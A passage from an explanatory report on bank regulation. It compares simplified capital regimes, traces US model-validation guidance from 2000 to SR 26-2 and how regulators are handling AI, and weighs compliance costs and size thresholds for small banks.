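| US | 8% of total assets | 160 million | 160 million |
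| UK | 8% minimum plus 3.5% buffer, of risk-weighted assets | 138 million | 207 million |
| EU | 8% minimum plus 2.5% buffer, of risk-weighted assets | 126 million | 189 million |

These figures leave out the additions that supervisors set for individual banks and the buffers that vary with the economy. The regimes also differ in what counts as capital, so the table doesn't rank the countries by strictness. But it shows that a leverage ratio is relatively strict for a bank with safe loans and lenient for one with risky loans.

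The amount of work differs too. In the US, the bank divides its capital by its assets. In the UK, it has to sort its loans into risk categories, but it has only one buffer to track and fewer forms to complete. In the EU, it also has to sort its loans, and it still has several buffers to track, though it gets some relief on the forms.

### Why simple rules should be strict

The BIS describes the Basel Committee's aim for small-bank rules as "conservative yet simple". A simple rule is less sensitive to risk, and the Committee's *Application of proportionality* (2026) says it should be more conservative to compensate.

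In the example, the American rule lets the bank switch from mortgages to company loans without raising more capital. If company loans pay better, the bank has a reason to switch. Hernández de Cos (2026) points out in *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks* that a leverage ratio used alone can encourage banks to hold riskier assets. Basel III combines it with the risk-weighted ratio so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. A small bank that uses only the leverage ratio loses this protection, and the extra capital is meant to replace it.

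How much extra is enough depends on the bank's assets. A leverage requirement is the stricter of the two when

risk-weighted assets ÷ total assets < leverage requirement ÷ risk-weighted requirement

A 9% leverage requirement is stricter than a 10.5% risk-weighted one (Basel's minimum plus its 2.5% buffer) if a bank's risk-weighted assets are less than about 86% of its total assets. With an 8% leverage requirement, that threshold falls to about 76%. The imaginary bank is at 60%, so the leverage ratio is still stricter for it. But a bank at 80%, with more business loans, would have needed extra capital to use the simple rule before July 2026 and now needs less than under the risk-weighted rule. Restoy thought in 2019 that a 9% ratio would probably make banks hold more capital, on average, than Basel III's risk-weighted minimum. The cut to 8% reduced the capital banks must hold in exchange for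 the simpler rule.

Small banks can also fail in large numbers. World Commerce Review's *Reforming EU banking regulations* reports that about 25 smaller British banks failed between 1991 and 1994 after a property crash. It recommends setting the leverage ratio above the risk-weighted requirement and restricting activities such as securitisation. Hernández de Cos concludes from the turmoil of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank was among the failures, that trouble at one bank can spread to others because they have similar business models, even if the first is not especially large.

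Japan has departed from the principle. In 2017 it required banks with no branches or subsidiaries abroad to hold capital of only 4% of risk-weighted assets, against Basel's 8%. Of the six jurisdictions that Castro Carvalho and colleagues studied, only Japan set a different minimum ratio for such banks.

### When a bank crosses the line

Suppose the imaginary bank is in the US and grows to $9.9 billion in assets. Another $100 million of lending would require it to calculate risk weights for every asset, probably with new staff and software. The bank might therefore stop growing or turn down a merger. The OECD warns that static rules can discourage firms from expanding, and suggests requirements that increase gradually as a firm grows.

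A bank close to a threshold might also have to change regimes repeatedly as its balance sheet fluctuates. Transitional rules prevent this. The US now gives a bank that falls out of compliance four quarters to recover, up from two. According to Orrick's *Prudential regulators finalize Community Bank Leverage Ratio modifications* (2026), a bank can use no more than eight such quarters in five years. If bad loans pushed the imaginary bank's ratio down to 7.8%, it would have a year to rebuild its capital or prepare for the full rules. But the longer period also lets a weakening bank spend more time under a rule that ignores how risky its loans are.

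The UK instead limits a bank's average assets over three years, so a single large loan will not put the bank over the limit. A bank breaches the trading-book limits only if it is above one of them in each of the last three months, or in more than half the months of the past year.

The British regime should also be easier to leave. The PRA started from the full rules and removed parts of them, partly so that a growing bank could return to the full version more cheaply. Small British banks already know how to weight their assets, whereas an American bank that has relied on the leverage ratio has to start again. The American approach saves a bank more work while it remains small but requires a bigger adjustment when it grows.

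### What supervisors find difficult

In the 2020 survey by the World Bank and Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, more than 80% of the 90 jurisdictions had tailored Basel standards for at least part of their financial systems. About half of these had different tiers of rules for different firms. None of the low-income countries did. Most authorities with tiers considered a firm's importance to the system (89%) and its complexity or risk (87%), and 71% also used supervisors' judgement.

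Besides the strain on supervisors' staff, the main obstacle they reported was higher compliance costs for banks. They reported both problems even though many had tailored the rules to reduce these burdens, and over 40% said that tailoring had made compliance easier for banks. This is partly because the survey measured difficulties against not implementing a standard at all, and even a simplified liquidity rule costs more to run than none.

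Respondents ranked the choice of criteria and thresholds next, followed by complaints of unequal treatment within the country and the difficulty of applying judgement consistently. They ranked regulatory arbitrage and weaker banks lower. They had largely dealt with most of the problems they reported, but had made limited progress on costs and on strain in their own offices. Fewer than 10% had seen unintended effects, such as risk moving to unregulated firms or banks merging or leaving the market. Others said it was too early to tell.

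Jurisdictions that applied the standards in full expected tailoring to cause somewhat different problems. They ranked unequal treatment first and placed the difficulty of comparing banks' finances in the top three.

### Whether separate rules are fair

A country with two regimes must write, supervise and update two sets of rules, plus a third set for banks moving between them. It may also favour one group of banks. Restoy warns that governments could use simplified rules as a kind of subsidy, protecting small banks from competition and delaying mergers that would make the industry more efficient. He would not want a regime to shelter small banks in a country that already has too many.

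Uniform rules can also distort competition. Hernández de Cos argues that applying complex rules to simple banking gives large, complex banks an advantage and may even encourage banks to become more complex. Most of the extra complexity of having two regimes falls on the regulator, because a small bank has to learn only its own regime, at least until it outgrows it.

This is a good answer to the claim that all banks should follow identical rules, provided that the simpler regime saves work without lowering the capital a bank needs for the same risks. That is harder to guarantee when the regime is voluntary, because banks can choose whichever rules suit them. After its switch to company loans, the imaginary bank would need 160 million of capital under the American leverage ratio and 189 million under a 10.5% risk-weighted requirement. The leverage ratio would therefore be most attractive to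 banks whose risks it understates most. Entry limits on trading would not keep this bank out of the simpler regime, because it does no trading. A supervisor would have to notice the change in its lending and have the power to return it to the full rules.

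## US guidance on checking bank models, from 2000 to its replacement in 2026

A small bank that never models its own capital requirement probably still uses other models. It may buy one to score loan applicants and another to estimate what a rise in interest rates would cost it. Checking such models is the closest thing in banking to AI evaluation, and US regulators have published guidance on it since at least 1997. The guidance has never been law, but many banks came to treat it as law, and some did more than the regulators say they wanted.

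In May 2000, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, sent them all a bulletin titled *Model Validation*. Its 1997 bulletin had dealt with credit-scoring models, but the new one covered financial models in general. The OCC had seen some banks damage their profits and reputations by relying on wrong estimates, and many more avoid large losses only by luck. It recommended three checks: someone independent reviews the model's logic, the bank compares the model with others, and the bank compares the model's predictions with what later happens. For a simple spreadsheet, a second person could build the same model from scratch, since two versions that agree exactly are unlikely to contain the same mistake.

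The OCC also warned that a bank could hide losses by changing a model. A slightly different assumption about how much interest rates will vary can make a bank's exposure look much smaller, and senior managers are unlikely to notice. The OCC therefore wanted an independent reviewer to check changes to existing models as well as new models.

The OCC acknowledged that validation can be costly, particularly for smaller banks. It let them use a review that was as independent as practicable. If they lacked the resources for that, senior managers themselves had to approve the models used for pricing and risk limits. But the OCC warned that managing a bank's risks with unvalidated models was potentially "an unsafe and unsound practice", which regulators can take action against.

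### How a bank validates a model

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued much fuller guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in April 2011. It covers how banks build, use and oversee models as well as how they validate them. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter.

A bank starts with an inventory of the models it uses, is developing or has recently retired. For each one, it records the purpose, the inputs, any restrictions on use, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validation. The inventory also helps the bank notice when several models depend on the same data or assumption, so that one error could affect them all.

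Before the bank uses a model, a reviewer assesses its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design suits the job. The reviewer asks why the developers chose these variables and whether their data resemble the bank's own customers. In a sensitivity analysis, the reviewer changes an input slightly and sees how far the output moves, since a large jump may mean that the model is unstable. The reviewer also tests extreme inputs to find where the model stops working.

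Ongoing monitoring begins when the model goes into use. Staff check that the data are still accurate, that nobody has changed the code without approval, and that the bank's customers and markets haven't changed in ways the model doesn't reflect. They benchmark the model by comparing its output with another model's. They also track overrides, cases where an employee overrules the model. If the employees' decisions consistently turn out better, the model probably needs revision.

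Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. One form, back-testing, uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. A test on the original data would reveal much less, because the developers fitted the model to that data.

All of this depends on what the regulators call effective challenge, which is critical analysis by people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. They need the right incentives, enough competence and enough influence. An analyst whose bonus depends on the volume of new loans may have little reason to report that a model is too generous. An independent analyst without influence may report the problem and be ignored. The people who use a model every day can't adequately replace these reviewers, because they are less likely to question an error that works in their favour.

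If the reviewers find significant flaws, the bank should stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until the flaws are fixed. If they can't be fixed, the bank should reject the model.

### A credit-scoring model with hidden code

In 2000 the OCC called it a common misconception that a vendor's model must work if many banks use it, because banks that checked vendors' models often found material errors in them. For example, a bank with $2 billion in assets might buy a model that estimates each loan applicant's chance of default from a vendor that treats the code as a trade secret, and trust the model because hundreds of other banks use it.

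Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that uses a vendor's model should ask the vendor for evidence of how it developed the model, test results and a clear account of the model's limitations. The bank then has to validate its own use of the model. Since it can't read the code, it relies more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking.

A bank checking a vendor's model might begin by asking whose loans the vendor used to build it. If most of the borrowers were salaried workers in cities and the bank lends to farmers who are paid once a year, the scores may be misleading. The bank can also submit invented applicants who differ in only one respect, such as income, and see whether the scores change sensibly. It can compare the model's scores with those from a credit bureau and look into the applicants whose two scores differ most.

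Outcomes analysis has to wait until some borrowers have defaulted. Suppose the bank makes 1,000 loans and gets these results:

| Model's rating | Loans | Defaults predicted | Defaults observed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low risk | 500 | 5 | 6 |
| Medium risk | 300 | 9 | 14 |
| High risk | 200 | 16 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 30 | 45 |

If the model's estimates were right and borrowers defaulted independently, the total would fall between about 20 and 40 roughly 19 times out of 20. A total of 45 suggests that the model underestimates risk. But it still ranks borrowers correctly, since those it rated riskier defaulted more often. The bank could therefore keep the model and either require better scores for a loan or add a margin to every estimate.

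Now suppose the bank had made only 200 loans, in the same proportions. The model would predict 6 defaults, and the expected range would run from about 2 to 10. Nine defaults would be the same rate as before, but could easily happen by chance. A small bank can therefore follow the guidance carefully and still not know whether its model works. It can also look at early signs such as late payments, or at results from the vendor's other customers. The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to expect vendors to monitor their products' performance and share the results.

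### How the guidance came to work as a requirement

SR 11-7 had no size threshold. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) passed it on to banks in the western United States with the instruction that all of them "should ensure" their policies were consistent with it. The regulators said that a community bank with a few fairly simple models might do significantly less than a large bank, but not how much less. A cautious banker therefore had to guess what an examiner would accept.

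At a workshop in 2006, a speaker from the OCC said that the agency had already responded to the growing importance of models by examining banks' validation processes, and that its 2000 bulletin set out what it expected. The speaker also said that validation was costly and depended critically on expertise.

The FDIC supervises many smaller banks, and in June 2017 it adopted SR 11-7 for them. The FDIC's *Adoption of Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017) generally applied the guidance to banks that had reported at least $1 billion in assets in four consecutive quarterly reports. It covered smaller banks only if their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky. The FDIC wanted its expectations to match those of the other two agencies, and many of its banks had come to rely more on models.

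But the FDIC had already been applying the guidance to the larger and more complex banks it supervised before formally adopting it, Levonian, Kiritz and Ravitz (2017) wrote in *Is Your Bank Ready for New Model Risk Guidance?*, published in the American Bankers Association's journal. They took the formal adoption as a sign that more banks would soon face closer scrutiny.

Two weeks after the FDIC's announcement, a vendor's blog post used stronger language. Ncontracts' *FDIC Guidance* (2017) told banks with more than $1 billion in assets that they "will be subject to" the guidance. A compliance officer who read that would have had little reason to think the guidance was optional. Because Ncontracts sells compliance software, it also had little incentive to correct that impression.

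In October 2025 the OCC acknowledged that banks had been doing more than necessary to check their models. Its *Model Risk Management* (2025) says that bankers had read the guidance as a set of prescriptive requirements, and that even small, simple banks had fully validated their models every year. Some had set up their own modelling teams in case a vendor's model became unavailable. The OCC did not estimate how many banks had done this or what they had spent.

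The text of SR 11-7 helps explain the misreading. The regulators wanted banks to review each model at least once a year, but the review could just confirm earlier work. They also thought it good practice to repeat the full validation "at some fixed interval". A reader could easily confuse the two and conclude that every model needs a full validation every year. The in-house teams may have come from advice to keep as much knowledge as possible inside the bank in case a vendor closed, although, according to a footnote, smaller banks might manage without their own model developers.

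A bank's internal auditors could then make the stricter reading hard to abandon. Under SR 11-7, they were supposed to check that staff followed the bank's own policy and validated models on time. Once a bank's policy required annual validation, a missed year would count as a failure even if no regulator had asked for validation every year.

The OCC said in 2025 that its guidance did not require annual model validation at community banks, which it defined as those with up to $30 billion in assets. It promised that examiners would not criticise a bank solely for how often or how thoroughly it validated its models, provided its choices were reasonable.

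### SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2. They expect the new guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which is 30 times the threshold the FDIC set for its banks in 2017.

The new guidance is 12 pages long, down from 21. It keeps effective challenge, the three parts of validation, and the advice to validate vendors' products. *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak, lists the annual review and the explicit responsibilities for boards of directors among the things the agencies removed. The Federal Reserve now describes a model inventory as common industry practice, whereas the 2011 guidance said that banks should maintain one. A bank may just list a model that matters little to its business and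 watch for changes that would make it matter more.

The definition of a model is narrower too. In 2011 it covered any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to produce estimates, even if the inputs were an expert's opinions. In 2026 the agencies added the word "complex", dropped mathematical theories, and excluded software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A program that rejects every applicant whose debts exceed half their income would probably fall outside the new definition, although it could turn away many good borrowers.

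All three agencies promise not to criticise banks for ignoring the guidance, but only the FDIC limits its promise to non-compliance "alone". The difference probably matters little, since all three kept their power to act against unsafe practices.

The imaginary $2 billion bank would now normally be outside the guidance in SR 26-2, but it would still have to obey lending laws. Those laws are why the FDIC, when it adopted the old guidance in 2017, reminded banks to check whether a model's variables might lead to unfair lending.

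The agencies also left out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself. They explained in a footnote that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, so it applies to a large bank's use of conventional machine learning to score applicants. If the bank's vendor replaces that product with a language model that reads applicants' bank statements, the guidance does not cover the new product. The bank would have to choose suitable checks under its own risk policies for a product whose workings are harder to explain.

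### What examiners ask about AI

The agencies do not yet seem to have issued their planned request for information on banks' use of AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the new guidance, said that they would do so "in the near future". In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned. It does not appear in the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to 2 December. The OCC published the April guidance as a bulletin and would probably have done the same with the request.

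In November the OCC published a framework for its examiners. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests that the strength of a bank's controls could depend on what would happen if an AI system failed or someone misused it, and on how much the system can do without a person. A simple program that can start payments might need tighter controls than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. SR 26-2, by contrast, excludes both simple rule-based software and the most advanced AI from its scope.

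Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework is not meant to create expectations for banks, and that they need not assess themselves against it. But *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that the framework gives banks insight into what examiners may consider. That gives banks an obvious reason to prepare, and SR 11-7 became a requirement in much the same way.

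State regulators have taken a similar approach. They supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). By June, federal examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations (PYMNTS, 2026, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*). In October, six people familiar with the matter said that regulators were increasing their scrutiny of AI (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

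Some vendors are again going further than the regulators. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026) calls the guidance a "rule" and says examiners are already questioning every bank, regardless of size, about AI. CIMCON has a commercial interest in that claim and is probably exaggerating when it says "every". Trade bodies also still treat model checking as normal work for small banks. When the agencies announced SR 26-2, the Independent Community Bankers of America was about to hold an introductory webinar on model risk, according to Independent Banker's *Agencies issue revised model risk management guidance*.

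### The British and Canadian versions

Other countries published guidance similar to SR 11-7. MathWorks' *What Is SR 11-7?* cites Britain's SS3/18, which covered models for stress tests. In May 2024 the PRA replaced it with SS1/23, which covers all kinds of models but applies only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Britain's threshold therefore depends on how a bank uses models, not on its total assets. A bank in the PRA's simplified capital regime can't use its own models for credit-risk capital, so SS1/23 normally won't apply to it.

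Canada has made the opposite choice from the US on both size and AI. OSFI published a new version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. The guideline applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and OSFI expects them to match their efforts to their size and risks. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. In Canada, the guideline would cover the imaginary $2 billion bank, though the bank could do less than a large one. It would still cover the product if the bank replaced its scoring model with a language model.

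### Whether the agencies were right to retreat

The best argument for the change is that small banks were doing work that even their regulator thought unnecessary. The old guidance may also have discouraged banks from using models. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that SR 11-7 was designed to prevent the use of bad models, whereas SR 26-2 takes into account the risk of not using models. If a bank can't afford to validate a credit-scoring model, it may rely instead on a loan officer's judgement, which nobody validates.

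The same article defends excluding generative and agentic AI, arguing that they change too quickly for any fixed framework and that existing expectations on risk management still apply. Rapid change is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but a weaker reason to leave out the general principles, because comparing a model's predictions with what happened is useful for almost any technology. The OCC's own framework for examiners treats some of those principles as potentially instructive for AI. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, also thinks examiners have tools they can use, in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*.

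Critics say the agencies have left banks to work out the hardest part themselves. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. The percentage is less alarming than it sounds because few people were using generative AI in 2021 and the figure isn't limited to banks. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach to that of the banking agencies.

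A more serious objection is that, although the agencies can still act against unsafe or unsound practices, they have made it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* reproduces an announcement that the OCC may take enforcement action against a large bank over practices that would not lead to the same response at a community bank. In October 2026 the most senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap the new limits on criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. If examiners can't object early to a poorly checked model, there may be no clear evidence against it until the bank has made a series of bad loans.

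A size threshold also doesn't reflect how many small banks buy the same product. If 200 banks with $2 billion in assets each use the same faulty scoring model, the fault affects banks with $400 billion in combined assets, though each is well below the $30 billion threshold. The agencies proposed new guidance on outside suppliers in September 2026 and extended the comment period in November (*Federal Reserve's Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance (2026)*), so what they will expect of such banks is not yet settled.

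The case for relieving small banks of annual validation is strong, but the OCC had already done that with a clarification in October 2025. The agencies replaced the whole guidance six months later, too soon to know whether the clarification had been enough.

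## What rules cost small banks, and what exemptions risk

The OCC did not say what small banks had spent on unnecessary model validation, and the banks may not have known. When a loan officer spends an hour on a disclosure form, that hour appears in the accounts as salary, not compliance. The Congressional Research Service's *An Analysis of the Regulatory Burden on Small Banks* gives this as one reason the burden is hard to measure. Some researchers therefore ask bankers for estimates, while others simulate the cost of extra staff or infer the burden from how far banks go to avoid a rule.

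### The fixed part of the bill

Someone at every bank has to read a new lending rule, rewrite the bank's procedures and update its forms. This takes about as long at a bank with 12 employees as at one with 1,200, but the larger bank can spread the cost over far more business.

The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016) measures the difference using a survey by state bank supervisors. It covers 469 of the 974 banks that replied, all commercial banks with usable figures for 2014 and no more than $10 billion in assets. It compares their compliance costs with their noninterest expenses, which are salaries, computing, premises and all other expenses except the interest a bank pays.

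| | Banks under $100 million | Banks of $1–10 billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average compliance cost | $163,800 | $1.8 million |
| Share of noninterest expenses | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| Implied noninterest expenses | $1.9 million | $62 million |

The larger banks spent 11 times as much on compliance but had about 33 times the expenses. Suppose every bank's compliance bill consists of a fixed sum *F* plus a constant share *v* of its expenses:

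- Small bank: *F* + (*v* × $1.9 million) = $163,800
- Larger bank: *F* + (*v* × $62 million) = $1.8 million

Solving these gives a *v* of about 2.7% and an *F* of about $110,000. The fixed cost is roughly two-thirds of the small bank's bill but 6% of the larger bank's. Real costs probably aren't linear, but the calculation shows how a modest fixed cost can produce a large gap.

The economists checked supervisors' confidential ratings of each bank's management and found no sign that larger banks spend relatively less because they comply less well. But they warned that small banks may exaggerate their costs and that the banks in the sample may not be typical.

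A later St. Louis Fed study used three years of survey answers from more than 1,000 banks and found a narrower gap. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which conducts the survey, reports in *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report* that compliance took nearly 10% of noninterest expenses at banks under $100 million and just over 5% at those above $1 billion. The implied cost for all community banks in 2016 was $5.4 billion, or 24% of their net income.

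*Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025) uses survey data from 2015 to 2024. Between 370 and 606 banks answered the survey each year, roughly a tenth of all US commercial banks. Siems compared the smallest quarter of these banks (below $188 million in assets in 2024) with the largest quarter (above $922 million). The table gives the lowest and highest yearly averages.

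| Type of expense | Share due to compliance, smallest quarter | Share due to compliance, largest quarter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Personnel | 11.0–15.5% | 5.6–9.6% |
| Data processing | 16.5–22.4% | 10.1–14.0% |
| Legal | 16.8–31.1% | 13.7–20.8% |
| Accounting and auditing | 41.2–49.9% | 25.7–39.9% |
| Consulting | 49.2–63.7% | 18.8–30.3% |

The gap was statistically significant every year for personnel, data processing and consulting, but in only one of the ten years for legal costs. It was widest for consulting, but that matters less because the St. Louis Fed found that consulting was one of the smallest compliance costs. Personnel accounted for more than 60% of the total.

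Siems is the chief economist of CSBS, which favours lighter rules for small banks. Siems and Ross concede in *Too Small to Scale* that bankers may differ on which expenses count as compliance and which as ordinary operations, and that the survey can't show whether compliance costs reduce profits. They also write that the smallest banks spend more than a fifth of their data-processing and personnel expenses on compliance, but the highest yearly average for personnel was 15.5%.

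A given cost hurts a bank more when the bank has less profit to pay it from. In 2013 economists at the Minneapolis Fed subtracted the pay of extra staff from the 2012 profits of about 5,400 banks with less than $1 billion in assets. They assumed a salary of $70,000 at rural banks and $90,000 at urban ones. One more employee would have reduced the annual profit of the median bank with under $50 million in assets by about 0.23% of its assets. It would have pushed 13% of banks this size into loss, and a second employee would have raised the figure to 33%. At a bank with $900 million in assets, a $70,000 salary is less than 0.01% of assets.

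The economists assumed that larger banks would need proportionally fewer new staff, which builds part of the gap into the result. When they reversed the assumption, the smallest banks were still among the most likely to become unprofitable. But they ignored the tax that banks would save and any benefit from the rules, which could include saving shareholders some of the cost of monitoring a bank's managers (Bisetti 2023). The simulation therefore shows how easily new costs could make the smallest banks unprofitable, but it does not measure what any actual rule has cost them.

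### Inferring the cost from what banks give up

*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) estimates the cost of the Dodd–Frank Act, the main US banking law passed after the financial crisis. From 2010, the act imposed extra rules on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and further rules on those above $50 billion. The paper bases its estimate on the profit banks gave up by staying small to avoid these rules, because bankers can exaggerate in a survey without losing anything.

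Alvero and colleagues assumed that, without the thresholds, bank sizes would follow a smooth curve, with larger banks steadily rarer. They measured how many more banks sat just below each threshold than the curve predicted. As a check, they ran the same test on data from before the act, and at $20 billion and $40 billion, where no new rules applied. They found no cost in either case.

The excess of banks below a threshold indicates how far banks will shrink to avoid the rules. At $10 billion, the largest bank willing to do so would otherwise have had about $11 billion in assets. That bank is indifferent between shrinking and complying, so the profit it loses by shrinking equals the cost of the rules. The loss is small, because a bank already at its most profitable size earns almost nothing extra from its last few loans. In the model, the loss as a share of profit is roughly half the square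 of the proportional cut in size:

½ × (1 ÷ 11)² ≈ 0.41%

This matches the full estimate for the $10 billion threshold, 0.41% of annual profits. The rules that began at $50 billion added 0.11%. With profits averaging 1.6% of assets, the cost to a $50 billion bank is:

$50 billion × 1.6% × 0.52% ≈ $4.16 million a year

Alvero and colleagues calculate that this would pay for 52 compliance officers. The amount is still far below the survey estimates they cite for the same law, which range from 1.8% to 9.9% of profits.

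Their result does not contradict the surveys of small banks. They left out banks with less than $1 billion in assets, and their method can't detect the cost of a rule that applies to banks of every size.

The estimate may also be too low for the banks it does cover. For a $10 billion bank, 0.41% of profits is about $660,000 a year. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a New York Fed blog post, a bank that crossed the threshold faced a new consumer regulator, annual stress tests (estimates of how it would fare in a severe recession) and a cap that roughly halved the average debit-card fee. A fast-growing bank might accept costs much higher than $660,000 rather than give up years of growth, so an estimate based on the banks that hold back could understate what the rules cost.

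### Slowing before $10 billion, then jumping past it

Liberty Street Economics reports that 48% of the quarterly observations of banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets were below $10 billion before Dodd–Frank, and 77% were afterwards. The share of banks just under the threshold that crossed it and stayed above it for a year also fell, from 15% (25 of 167 observations) to 7% (16 of 217).

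Much smaller banks have behaved the same way. A 1995 reform left banks with more than $250 million in assets facing a more rigorous assessment than smaller banks under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to serve their local communities. Asset growth at banks just under that size then fell by 4.4 percentage points compared with similar banks, according to *Strategically Staying Small* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022).

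Few banks that get close to the $10 billion threshold stay below it. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, counted 93 banks that had reached $8 billion at some point before 2015. Only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Banks approaching the threshold took in deposits more slowly, then crossed it by buying larger and riskier banks than they otherwise would have. This makes sense if much of the new cost is fixed, because a bank with $15 billion in assets can spread that cost over about 50% more assets than a bank with $10.1 billion.

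Marsh and Jacobs (2026), in *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, followed banks that had less than $10 billion in assets in 2010 and survived to 2024. Sixty-one crossed $10 billion, and four of those also passed $50 billion. The other 57 grew at a median rate of 9.9% a year, or 4.6% without mergers. Mergers made little difference among the banks that stayed below $10 billion, where the corresponding rates were 4.9% and 4.3%.

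Inflation also pushed some banks towards the threshold. Prices rose by about 41% from 2010 to 2024, so the $10 billion threshold fell to about $7 billion in 2010 money. Still, 95% of US banks have $6 billion or less in assets, so the threshold does not affect most of them.

Whether borrowers suffer when banks limit their growth is less clear. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds expanded their lending more slowly and charged higher interest rates on syndicated loans, which several lenders share. Ballew and colleagues found no such change in small-business lending or in broader measures of loan rates, and concluded that banks mainly limited their purchases of securities.

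The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) argues that thresholds have accelerated consolidation and shifted costs to consumers. The New York Fed economists were less worried about banks staying small, because the failure of a very large bank endangers the whole financial system and discouraging growth may reduce that danger. This is a reasonable defence of a $250 billion threshold, but a weaker defence of a $10 billion one, since a bank of that size poses no such danger and the threshold can encourage it to buy a risky competitor.

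### Why there are fewer small banks

The United States had 14,469 commercial banks in 1984, 5,338 in 2015 and 3,914 in 2024. Most of the decline came before Dodd–Frank, and the pace has hardly changed since, though bankers often blame regulation. The number of banks fell by an average of 3.2% a year from 1984 to 2015 and 3.4% a year from 2015 to 2024.

Changes in branching law explain part of the earlier decline. Banks once faced tight limits on opening branches in other states, so a company often needed a separate bank in each state. A 1994 federal law removed most of these limits, and many banks then merged. Between 1984 and 2022, the number of banks fell by more than two-thirds while the number of branches rose from about 41,000 to 70,000.

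The effects of technology are harder to separate from those of regulation. Like compliance, software is largely a fixed cost, so it also gives large banks an advantage. If small banks are less profitable, a simple comparison with large ones can't show which cost is responsible.

Interest rates also affect how many banks open and how many merge. After 2008, very low rates reduced what banks could earn from lending, which made starting a bank less attractive. When rates rose after the pandemic, the value of banks' existing assets fell, and so did the return owners could get by selling their banks. Marsh and Jacobs report that mergers peaked at about 440 in 2000, a decade before Dodd–Frank, then numbered around 200 a year between 2012 and 2020 and only 70 in 2024.

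Bank formation is better evidence against regulation. Fewer new banks opened after Dodd–Frank, and Alvero and colleagues note that openings recovered after Congress relaxed the law in 2018, though interest rates had also begun to recover by then. In their simulation, the rules that apply at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets reduced the number of banks by only 0.18% and explained only 3% of the fall in banks' market value after the crisis.

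Feldman, in *The surprising truth about community bank consolidation*, reported that higher regulatory costs had not yet made community banks merge faster than past patterns would predict. Feldman had also worked on the Minneapolis Fed's simulation of staff costs, so presumably did not think the costs trivial. Regulation has probably contributed to the decline in community banks, especially the smallest, but it is a poor explanation for most of the decline. Measuring its effect more precisely would require a group of similar banks exempt from the rules that apply to all banks, and no such group exists.

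### Lighter rules for mid-sized banks

Complaints about the burden on small banks helped create support for deregulation, but some of the relief went to much larger banks. In 2018 the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the threshold for Dodd–Frank's enhanced standards from $50 billion to $100 billion (Banes, De Ghenghi and colleagues, *Visual Memorandum*, 2019). In 2019 regulators sorted the banks above the new threshold into four categories, mainly by size but also by other indicators, such as cross-border activity and reliance on short-term funding (OCC, 2019).

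The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) describes how the requirements increase:

| Category | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| $100–250 billion | Supervisors' stress test every two years; some liquidity rules |
| $250–700 billion | Supervisors' stress test every year; the bank's own test every two years; tighter liquidity rules; an additional leverage ratio |
| $700 billion or more | Both stress tests every year; stricter liquidity rules; capital must reflect gains and losses on bonds the bank may sell |
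| Banks important to the world economy | All of these, plus extra capital and other loss-absorbing funds |

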